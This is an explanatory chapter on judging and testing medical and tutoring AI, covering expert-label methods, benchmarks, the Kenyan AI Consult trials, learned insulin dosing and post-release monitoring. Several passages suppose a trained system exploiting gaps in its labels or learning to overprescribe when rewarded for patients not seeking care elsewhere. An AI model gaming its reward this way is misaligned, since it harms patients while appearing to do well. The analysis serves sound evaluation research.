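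### Consistency and discrimination

Another approach needs only one expert, who judges the same cases more than once. Weiss and Shanteau argued in 2003 that an expert should at least be able to tell different cases apart and give the same judgement when a case comes up again. Their score divides discrimination by inconsistency. In a simple version,

score = variance between the expert's average marks for different cases / variance between repeated marks for the same case

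Suppose a marker gives three essays 5, 9 and 13 marks in May and 7, 11 and 15 in June. The averages are 6, 10 and 14, which have a variance of 16. Each pair of repeated marks has a variance of 2, and dividing 16 by 2 gives a score of 8. The score has to include discrimination because a marker who gave every essay 12 would be perfectly consistent but would not separate better essays from worse ones.

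However, a second marker might give the best essay 5 and 7, the middle one 9 and 11, and the worst one 13 and 15. This marker also scores 8, despite ranking the essays in reverse order of quality. A marker who graded only the handwriting could score even higher.

A low self-consistency score is more informative than a high one. Pathologists who repeat only about half of their own diagnoses of atypia can't be reliable guides to it, whatever the correct diagnoses are. A developer can use the score to drop graders or to find questions that nobody answers consistently, but it can't establish that the remaining graders are right. Repeated cases have to be far enough apart that experts don't remember their earlier marks.

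### Experts who agree with their colleagues

A simpler way to choose among many experts is to see whose decisions are most like everyone else's. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, explain why this can work for yes-or-no questions. If an expert is right with probability pᵢ and a colleague with probability p, and their errors are independent, they make the same decision with probability

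pᵢp + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − p)

Agreement with colleagues identifies the better doctors only if those colleagues are right more often than not. For example, one doctor might be right 90% of the time and another 60%. If a colleague is right 80% of the time, the better doctor will agree with them on 74% of cases and the worse one on 56%. But if the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the better doctor will agree on 42% of cases and the worse one on 48%.

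Kurvers and colleagues tested whether doctors who agree more with their colleagues are also more accurate, using two sets of medical decisions whose correct answers were later established. In the first, 101 American radiologists each read 155 mammograms. Follow-up showed which women developed cancer within a year and which remained free of it for two years. In the second, 40 dermatologists judged whether 108 skin lesions were melanomas, and tissue examination established the correct diagnoses. The rank correlation between a doctor's accuracy and average agreement with colleagues was 0.56 for the radiologists and 0.83 for the dermatologists. It was 0.84 both among people forecasting political events and among people judging which of two cities was larger. Good performers gave more similar answers than poor performers, who made many different mistakes.

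The researchers then chose doctors by their similarity on some of the cases and measured their accuracy on the rest. Between 20 and 30 decisions were enough to pick out a better-than-average group. That is far fewer than the 290 test items needed to tell a doctor who is 80% accurate from one who is 70% accurate, because picking a group that is better on average is easier.

Doctors whose judgements were more similar to their colleagues' were more accurate only on cases that the majority got right. They were no more accurate on the other cases, which the researchers call "wicked", so choosing doctors by similarity won't find the people who can solve those cases. The method would also have worked badly for the judges who agreed about teachers but couldn't identify the effective ones.

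Simple agreement can also favour doctors who always give the more common answer. Suppose 17% of the women in a test set have cancer, about the share in the mammogram data, and radiologists catch 80% of the cancers and correctly clear 85% of the healthy women. Two such radiologists will agree on about 73% of the cases if their errors are independent. A third radiologist who cleared every woman without looking would agree with each of them on about 74%. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor's accuracy may differ between sick and healthy patients, and suggest that future work could use kappa, which would give the third radiologist a score of zero.

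Experts may also judge cases similarly because they share ideas rather than skill. *Identifying clusters of raters with a common notion*, a study of how dentists diagnose worn teeth, looks for groups of raters who seem to understand the condition in the same way. It recommends interviewing each group's members to find out which signs they rely on and whether those signs are useful. This takes more work than calculating a single similarity score, but it could reveal that a minority is following a better rule.

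### Surprisingly popular answers

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that people's confidence followed how widely others shared their answer, not whether it was correct. Giving more weight to confident answers therefore may not favour a well-informed minority. The study paired up people's answers without letting them talk and took the more confident answer each time. This beat the better member of the pair when most people were right, but did worse when most were wrong.

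In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person to answer a question and to predict how others will answer it. Their method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, historic city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect most people to get it wrong. Suppose 60% say yes, but people predict on average that 75% will. "No" then gets 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so it is the *surprisingly popular* answer, and it is correct.

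To see why this works, imagine that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. People who know these two figures, but are unsure which applies, will predict something in between. The actual share will therefore be below their predictions if the true answer is no, and above them if it is yes. The argument requires people to have a fair idea of how others would answer in both situations, which is more plausible for doctors in the same specialty than for strangers.

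Across 490 questions of various kinds, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. In the medical test, 25 dermatologists with an average of 10.5 years' experience judged skin lesions as benign or malignant. Each saw 60 of 80 images of lesions that had already been biopsied. The surprisingly popular diagnoses agreed with the biopsies better than those from majority voting or confidence-based methods. But the study was small, and differences between such methods are hard to detect. In the researchers' simulations with 50 questions and 30 people, the method's real advantage was statistically significant only 40% of the time.

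An experiment on art may offer the most useful result for medicine. Professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but a majority vote of the panel had only a 10% chance. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, so they leaned towards a low price, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. A panel of doctors could reject a rare diagnosis for the same reason. The surprisingly popular method needed only about a quarter of the votes, rather than half, to call a work expensive.

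The "surprisingly popular" method can't supply evidence that nobody on the panel has. Before the arrhythmia trial, no way of counting doctors' votes could have revealed the death rates it found. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* notes that researchers have mostly tested the method on facts and rarely on predictions, which make up much of what doctors and teachers have to judge.

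### Paying people to answer honestly

All these methods assume that experts report what they really think. In 2004 Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. As in the method above, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share who gave it / share predicted)

with a further reward for accurate predictions. (The predicted share is a kind of average of everyone's predictions.)

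Suppose a developer asks graders whether they checked the dose in the last answer. If 30% say no when people predicted 20%, each grader who says no scores ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, and each who says yes scores ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. A grader who skipped the check will tend to take that as evidence that others did too, and so expect "no" to be more common than people predict. That grader should then expect to score best by admitting it.

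*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested a scoring method meant to reward honesty by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. The method heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. This scoring improves the honesty of labels but doesn't check their accuracy, so a physician who sincerely believes in an outdated treatment gains nothing by changing their answer. Graders would also have to trust that they wouldn't lose their jobs for admitting they had skipped a check.

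### Settling disagreements by discussion

When experts vote, their reasons don't count. Suppose two English teachers mark down an essay because they think the pupil invented a quotation, and a third opens the book and finds it. The third teacher would lose a vote, but showing the others the page should settle the question. In *adjudication*, experts first judge each case alone, then discuss the cases on which they differ, giving their reasons and sources. The aim is often to produce a *reference standard*, the best available determination of the truth about each case.

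In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied adjudication for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-point scale, from no disease to the most advanced stage. They then reviewed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

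| Method | Share of moderate or worse cases identified |
|---|---|
| Each specialist alone | 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% |
| Majority of the three | 88.1% |
| Discussion | 100%, by definition |

The majority missed 25 of the 210 cases that the panel finally judged to be moderate or worse. The discussions showed why. Dust on a camera lens can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and the specialists learned to recognise such marks because they recurred across images. The specialists had also drawn the boundaries between grades in different places, and agreeing on more precise definitions resolved many disagreements.

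The 100% in the table shows the weakness of this evidence, because Krause and colleagues measured the specialists against a consensus that the same specialists had reached. They didn't check that consensus against later loss of sight. The corrections for dust are convincing because anyone can look for the same mark on other images. A decision that a borderline case is moderate rather than mild is harder to verify. The panel discussed only the images its members disagreed on, so a mistake that all three made would have stayed in the reference standard. A developer can look for such mistakes by asking a different panel to review a random sample of the unanimous cases.

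Discussion can't settle every disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research that separates resolvable from irresolvable disagreements in adjudication. Two doctors who disagree because one missed a test result can resolve the disagreement quickly, but discussing the evidence won't settle how much a year with side effects is worth to a patient.

Panels are expensive, but a developer may need them for only a small part of the data. Krause and colleagues trained their system on about 1.7 million images with ordinary grades. They used adjudicated grades for only 3,737 other images, to guide choices such as image resolution. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a system that could predict fairly well which eye images would divide experts, so a clinic could send those straight to a panel. Disagreement about health advice is much harder to predict, so developers will probably have to collect separate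 grades first to find out which answers need discussion.

### Deference to senior experts

A discussion can also end in agreement because one person has more authority. Suppose a senior doctor is right 85% of the time and two junior colleagues are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of the three would be right about 91% of the time. If the juniors always defer to the senior doctor, the panel is right only 85% of the time, and every recorded decision is unanimous.

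Some projects defer to seniority by having two people grade each case and a senior colleague settle their disagreements. This is quicker than a discussion, but it makes the senior colleague's errors part of the reference standard. Anyone who later used that standard to compare the three would overestimate the senior colleague's accuracy.

It can be hard to tell from the results whether a panel member was skilful or merely persuasive. In the retina study, one specialist's original grades were much closer to the final consensus than those of the other two. That specialist may have been the best grader or won more of the arguments. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing the results of different panels to help distinguish these explanations. A panel can also reduce the risk of persuasiveness deciding the grade by having everyone write down a grade and a reason before the discussion, letting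 the most senior member speak last, and recording what evidence led anyone to change their mind.

A system's reported accuracy depends on the reference standard used to measure it, so regulators have reason to ask about that standard. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If the standard comes from clinicians' judgements, manufacturers should also describe the grading protocol and assess how much those judgements vary. To make that assessment, they need to keep each clinician's original grade as well as the panel's final verdicts.

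## Testing the decisions of a trained system

A system can learn to exploit gaps in even carefully checked training labels, so developers also have to test what the finished system does. They can score it on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), ask experts to compare its answers with those of practitioners, try it on simulated patients or pupils, run it silently alongside practitioners at work, or assign it at random and compare what happens to patients or pupils. Each test in this list comes closer than the last to measuring the results that matter, but is also slower and more expensive.

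### Benchmark scores

A benchmark can show that a system has knowledge it could use, and developers can rerun it for every new version. But a score only covers the questions in the set. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, classified 18,707 questions from six public health benchmarks. Only 5.5% were about managing a chronic disease, which is the main reason for 39% of visits to American doctors' offices. Only 11% were about children or people over 65. Of 73 questions involving suicidal thoughts, only nine came from the newest group of benchmarks, which includes conversations with a chatbot.

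Suppose a model answers 50% of chronic-disease questions well and 90% of all others. It would score about 88% on the benchmarks' mix of questions but 74% on the mix that doctors see. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks can't show whether models do worse on the neglected topics. Scores can also miss errors within a topic. Farrow and colleagues found that a hundredfold overdose barely changed a rubric score.

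### Blinded comparison by experts

In a blinded comparison, experts rate answers without knowing who wrote them, so they can't favour colleagues or mark down a machine. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) used this method to test advice for people with diabetes, based on readings from glucose monitors. Clinicians and a language model each supplied 144 answers, and each answer received three ratings. The model averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.58, with the largest gap in empathy.

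The raters flagged a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings for the model and 3 of 432 for the clinicians. With so few, the true rate for either could be from about 0.1% to 2%, so the model could be several times more dangerous than the clinicians, or several times safer. The comparison also can't show what a patient would do after reading the advice, and any mistaken belief the raters share will affect the result.

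### Simulated patients and pupils

Unlike a written question, a simulated patient lets a system ask questions and revise its conclusions. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a study in which AMIE, a medical system from Google, did better than primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures in simulated interviews. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight physicians with five AI systems on 150 invented cases in Polish. The designers of an invented case choose the diagnosis, so they can mark an answer right or wrong about as clearly as medicine allows.

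Simulations also let developers test doses that would be too risky to try on people. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a learned policy kept virtual patients' blood sugar in the safe range for longer than a standard dose calculator did, with fewer dangerous lows. But if a simulator leaves out how a fever changes the body's response to insulin, a policy can pass the test and still give the wrong dose to someone with flu. The simulated student described earlier had the same kind of gap, because it never forgot a word.

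### Members of the public using chatbots

Simulated patients may also explain themselves better than real people do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out. In one scenario, a student had a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

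| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right action about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models therefore didn't help people, although the models could solve most of the cases on their own.

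Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The replies included an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of them were correct. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but in the replies one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

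Benchmark questions on the same topics didn't predict these results. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the scores were higher and only weakly related to those of real people. But the participants weren't ill, and a person in pain might describe the pain more fully or might panic. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details, but someone would have to test that with people.

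### Running silently beside practitioners

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship rather than a medical degree. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to review the officer's notes during the visit and show a green, yellow or red alert. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can then ignore it.

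AI Consult can also run in *shadow mode*, which records its alerts without showing them to anyone. This shows how well the system handles real notes and how often it would interrupt, without any risk from its advice. Reviewing the visits afterwards can also show whether the alerts were good. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared the final alerts, both shown and silent, with physicians' ratings. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last treatment signal was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For decisions about which tests to order, the colours were unrelated to the errors.

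Running a system silently can't show what people will do with its alerts. When Penda first showed alerts to officers, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as among officers who couldn't see them. The share fell to 20% after Penda made the system faster, coached the officers and told them how they compared with colleagues.

Hiding a system's alerts from clinicians can also be uncomfortable. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who had no access to AI Consult. The system was running silently and had produced several red alerts about the heart and lungs that the officer could not see. Showing them might have saved the patient, but about 40% of visits in that group ended with a red alert, so a red alert before a death is weak evidence that showing it would have prevented the death.

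### AI Consult and physicians' ratings

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its officers in 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analysed almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, which began after the first month, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

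These results are based on physicians' opinions of written notes. Where two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was low (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Officers with AI Consult also wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the record rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the raters. Ratings by its models showed a larger fall in treatment errors (19% to 22%), perhaps because officers had learned to write notes that language models rate well.

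Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officers had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call.

Another result shows that patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), probably because they felt the officer had taken them seriously. A system rewarded when patients don't seek care elsewhere could learn to overprescribe.

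### AI Consult and patients' results

A separate trial used patients' results as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. *Treatment failure* meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the patient's group, independently decided whether each reported event counted. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice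 but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Experts agreed that the treatment plan was appropriate | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

In the first row, more patients failed with AI Consult, but the odds ratio favours it. These results may differ because the odds ratio is adjusted to compare patients within the same clinic, and the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, the raw percentages would make AI Consult look worse than it was. The interval for the odds ratio includes no effect. The researchers estimate that AI Consult could have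 prevented as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one extra.

Experts again rated the officers' decisions more highly, but this doesn't show that patients benefited. Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, so some of what the experts liked may have been the model's own writing.

Both findings could also be correct. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even after poor treatment. If AI Consult prevents seven treatment errors in every 100 visits, and each error would have raised the risk of treatment failure by 5 percentage points, it prevents about 3.5 failures per 1,000 patients. The model costs an average of four US cents a patient to run, so that benefit would be worth having, but the trial was too small to detect it.

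Two weeks is also too short to observe some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the defect. If the infant would have stayed well for those two weeks anyway, the trial's main outcome wouldn't have captured the benefit. But one success can't show how often the tool helps, or how often it distracts an officer from something else.

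### Learned insulin doses

Insulin dosing has been the clearest route for reinforcement learning into patient care, because blood sugar responds within hours. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to build a model of how blood sugar changes. A policy then learned doses by interacting with that model, while a second part of the training kept its doses close to those doctors prescribed.

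The researchers first tested the policy on 226 insulin doses for 40 past patients. Its recommendations differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. These figures measure agreement with the panel, so a dose better than the panel's would count as an error. After further blinded reviews and a test inside a hospital's computer system, 16 patients received the recommended doses. Their average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severely low blood sugar. But there was no comparison group, and hospital patients on insulin would normally improve under a doctor's care too.

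A randomised trial published in 2025 made that comparison for another AI dosing system, although it isn't clear whether this system used reinforcement learning. The trial included 149 hospital patients, according to JoVE. Epocrates reports that blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the AI system and 73.6% with senior physicians. The trial tested whether the system was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance, here 6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 better, so the system met that standard, but the result doesn't show that it was better than the physicians. EMJ's *Is AI Safe and Effective in T2D Insulin Titration?* points out that the trial lasted five days and that the patients' diabetes was relatively well controlled.

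The University of Virginia's *New CDT algorithm can better manage type 2 diabetes, study finds* (2026) describes a smaller but longer trial, in which 30 people adjusted their insulin for 16 weeks. One group used a continuous glucose monitor and weekly advice from an algorithm, and the other checked their own blood sugar. The first group's time in the safe blood sugar range rose from 54.1% to 75.3%. Because this group had both the monitor and the advice, the trial can't separate the effects of the two. The university doesn't describe the algorithm as reinforcement learning.

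All these trials measured blood sugar, a surrogate outcome supported by good evidence. None was large or long enough to count the heart attacks or cases of blindness that treatment is meant to prevent.

### Trials of tutoring systems

Tutoring trials can measure learning directly, but the choice of test can reverse the result. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some pupils used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version that teachers had set up to give hints rather than answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. All then took an exam without help.

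| | Practice marks compared with books and notes | Exam marks compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | no significant difference |

The ordinary chatbot did harm, probably because pupils used it to get answers. The other avoided that harm without clearly improving learning. A developer who looked only at practice would have missed this and judged both chatbots excellent. The exam came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show what pupils remembered months later.

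Other systems advise a human tutor or work under one. *Tutor CoPilot* (Rose Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that suggests what tutors might say next, such as a guiding question, in a trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren. Pupils whose tutors had the tool passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. The gain was 9 percentage points for pupils of the lower-rated tutors, which makes sense if the tool mostly supplies what better tutors already know.

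*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Google's LearnLM wrote messages to pupils, and human tutors checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with little or no change. Pupils who got this help solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. This is a harder test than repeating the problem just discussed. But the trial was small and exploratory, and because tutors could stop bad messages, it doesn't show how LearnLM would do alone.

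These outcomes were measured minutes or days after the teaching. A trial could add an unaided test a term later at little cost, and the harm the ordinary chatbot did in Turkey is a good reason to add one.

### Why trials can't supply the reward

If randomised trials are the best test, it might seem that developers should train on their results. The number of patients makes this impractical. Suppose 20% of patients with some illness die, and a new policy would reduce this to 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier to compare two doctors, each group needs about

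n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.20 − 0.18)² ≈ 6,000

One comparison of one fixed policy therefore takes 12,000 patients. The medical training run described earlier had 300 steps, and each step changed the policy, so testing every version this way would take 3.6 million patients. Each test would also need to be much larger, because successive versions differ by much less than two percentage points. Detecting a fall from 20% to 19.9% would take about 2.5 million patients in each group.

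Patient survival would be an impractical reward, even if training doesn't need a significant result at every step. AlphaGo Zero learned from single games, and a developer could similarly use each patient's survival as a noisy reward. The run would then need 153,600 patients, one for each answer, which a large health system could supply. But if the reward is survival at 90 days, each step would take 90 days, and 300 steps would take 74 years. GRPO also compares eight answers to the same question, whereas a patient can receive only one course of treatment. And at every step, an untested policy would choose patients' treatment.

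Real trials often need more patients than the formula suggests. An officer's habits affect the care of all their patients, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of different officers. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their sample size by 1.5 to allow for this. They planned for a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. They would have needed about 16,000 patients in each group to detect a fall to 1.5%, which is close to the effect they eventually estimated. They cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients in all to detect effects on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

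Teaching is easier to test than medicine because every pupil's mark helps measure the difference between two policies, while most patients survive under either one. Detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 pupils in each group. If schools assign whole classes of 25, and 15% of the variance in marks lies between classes, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6, to about 1,800 pupils, or 72 classes, in each group. A trial of this size is feasible for a finished tutor, but not for every step of its training.

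Better statistics can somewhat reduce the number of patients needed. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) used language models to turn text about participants into numbers and to predict their outcomes, then adjusted for the predictions when comparing the groups. This made the estimates more precise in their case studies. If such predictions explained 20% of the variation in survival, the trial above would need 4,800 patients in each group instead of 6,000, which is still too many for it to serve as a training signal.

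### Models replaced before a trial ends

AI companies release new models faster than researchers publish trials. AI Consult used GPT-4o when the Kenyan trial's sponsor, the health organisation PATH (2025), announced the trial's launch in March 2025. GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa* reported that results were due by the end of that year, but the journal did not accept the paper until June 2026. Two months later, researchers were comparing physicians with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in the Polish simulation. OpenAI's later o3 scored 60% on HealthBench, compared with 32% for GPT-4o.

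The objection is valid against any claim that the trial measured what AI can do now, and Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate. But the results still have some value when the model changes, because some of AI Consult's limits had little to do with the model's knowledge. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily change that, and could make matters worse if it were slower, which is why Penda had preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models.

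Most of the delay also came after the last patient had enrolled. Enrolment took twelve weeks, and the paper was accepted almost eleven months later. Researchers could shorten the delay by preparing the analysis in advance and publishing the main result as soon as it is ready.

*Adaptive trials* deal with the problem more directly by following rules, fixed in advance, for dropping a treatment, adding another or changing how many patients receive each. RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments, compared several drugs with the same usual-care group. It began in March 2020 and by June had found, in a comparison of more than 6,000 patients, that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths within 28 days from 25.7% to 22.9%. The trial then continued with other drugs. A hospital could add a new model to a running trial in the same way, although data from patients who had used the old model would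 provide little evidence about the new one.

A trial can also test several versions of a system at once. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested two versions of an AI agent that helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment, and compared both with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. The two versions performed similarly, so the researchers pooled their results. This gives some reason to expect that a third, similar version would do about as well.

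Another option is to test the whole service, including its updates. Some clinics would receive whatever version the developer currently supplied, and the others would receive none. A health service could use the results to decide whether to subscribe, but good results from several versions could hide the harm done by another. Developers would still need to rerun benchmarks and silent tests before each update. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers describe planned changes in advance, along with the tests those changes must pass, and then make them without a new application.

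### Whether randomising is fair, and who takes part

Random assignment withholds a system from some people, which would be wrong if doctors already had good evidence that it saved lives. For example, nobody needs a trial to justify a program that blocks a tenfold dosing error. But when the benefit is uncertain, patients without the system may be better off, as the patients on placebo were in the arrhythmia trial. Penda could also justify giving AI Consult to only half its officers because a gradual introduction let it find faults before everyone depended on the tool. One fault was that responses slowed badly when many officers used it at once.

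Trials can still be too narrow. The Kenyan trial took place in one private network of mostly urban clinics, which already audited its staff. It excluded patients who needed emergency care, and only 1.5% of its patients were over 55. It therefore provides little evidence about how the tool would perform in a rural public clinic with weaker supervision, where it might help more, or for an elderly patient with four diseases. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* adds that the findings still need to be tested in richer countries.

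*Staged release* can address both problems. If a health service can introduce a system in only ten clinics a month, it can choose the order by lottery and compare clinics that have the system with those still waiting. Every clinic eventually gets it, unless the early results are bad, and the comparison covers rural clinics as well as urban ones. The waiting clinics also show whether results would have changed anyway, for instance because the malaria season ended.

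Trials also need someone independent to watch for harm. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could have recommended changing, suspending or ending the trial. This review mattered more than usual because Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

### Monitoring after release

Some harms are too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect. If a system causes no serious harm in n visits, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. After 9,000 visits without serious harm, the rate could still be as high as one in 3,000. Penda receives about 400,000 visits a year, so at that rate AI Consult could seriously harm about 133 patients a year. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 visits without serious harm, and Penda receives roughly that many in a month.

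This calculation assumes that somebody would notice the harm. At Penda, any member of staff can report a safety concern, and a quality team reviews each report. Staff made only 12 reports in the ten weeks of the first study, and none showed that AI Consult's advice had caused harm. But staff are unlikely to report a mistake that nobody noticed, such as an unnecessary drug that the patient tolerated. A team that also reviewed a random sample of visits each month would find some of these mistakes.

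Developers also need to watch for measures that improve without benefiting patients. Penda tracks the share of visits that end with an unresolved red alert, which is quick to calculate and shows whether officers respond. But the alert depends on the model's rating, so an officer can clear it either by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence to the notes that changes the rating. If the share keeps falling while physicians reviewing a sample of visits find as many errors as before, officers have learned to clear alerts without improving treatment.

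Monitoring can show that something has changed, but often not why. If treatment failures rise after an update, the cause could be the new model or an outbreak of flu. A health service could keep a small, randomly chosen group of clinics on the previous version for a few weeks after each update. If failures rise equally in both groups, the update is probably not the cause. If they rise only in clinics with the new version, the service can switch those clinics back.
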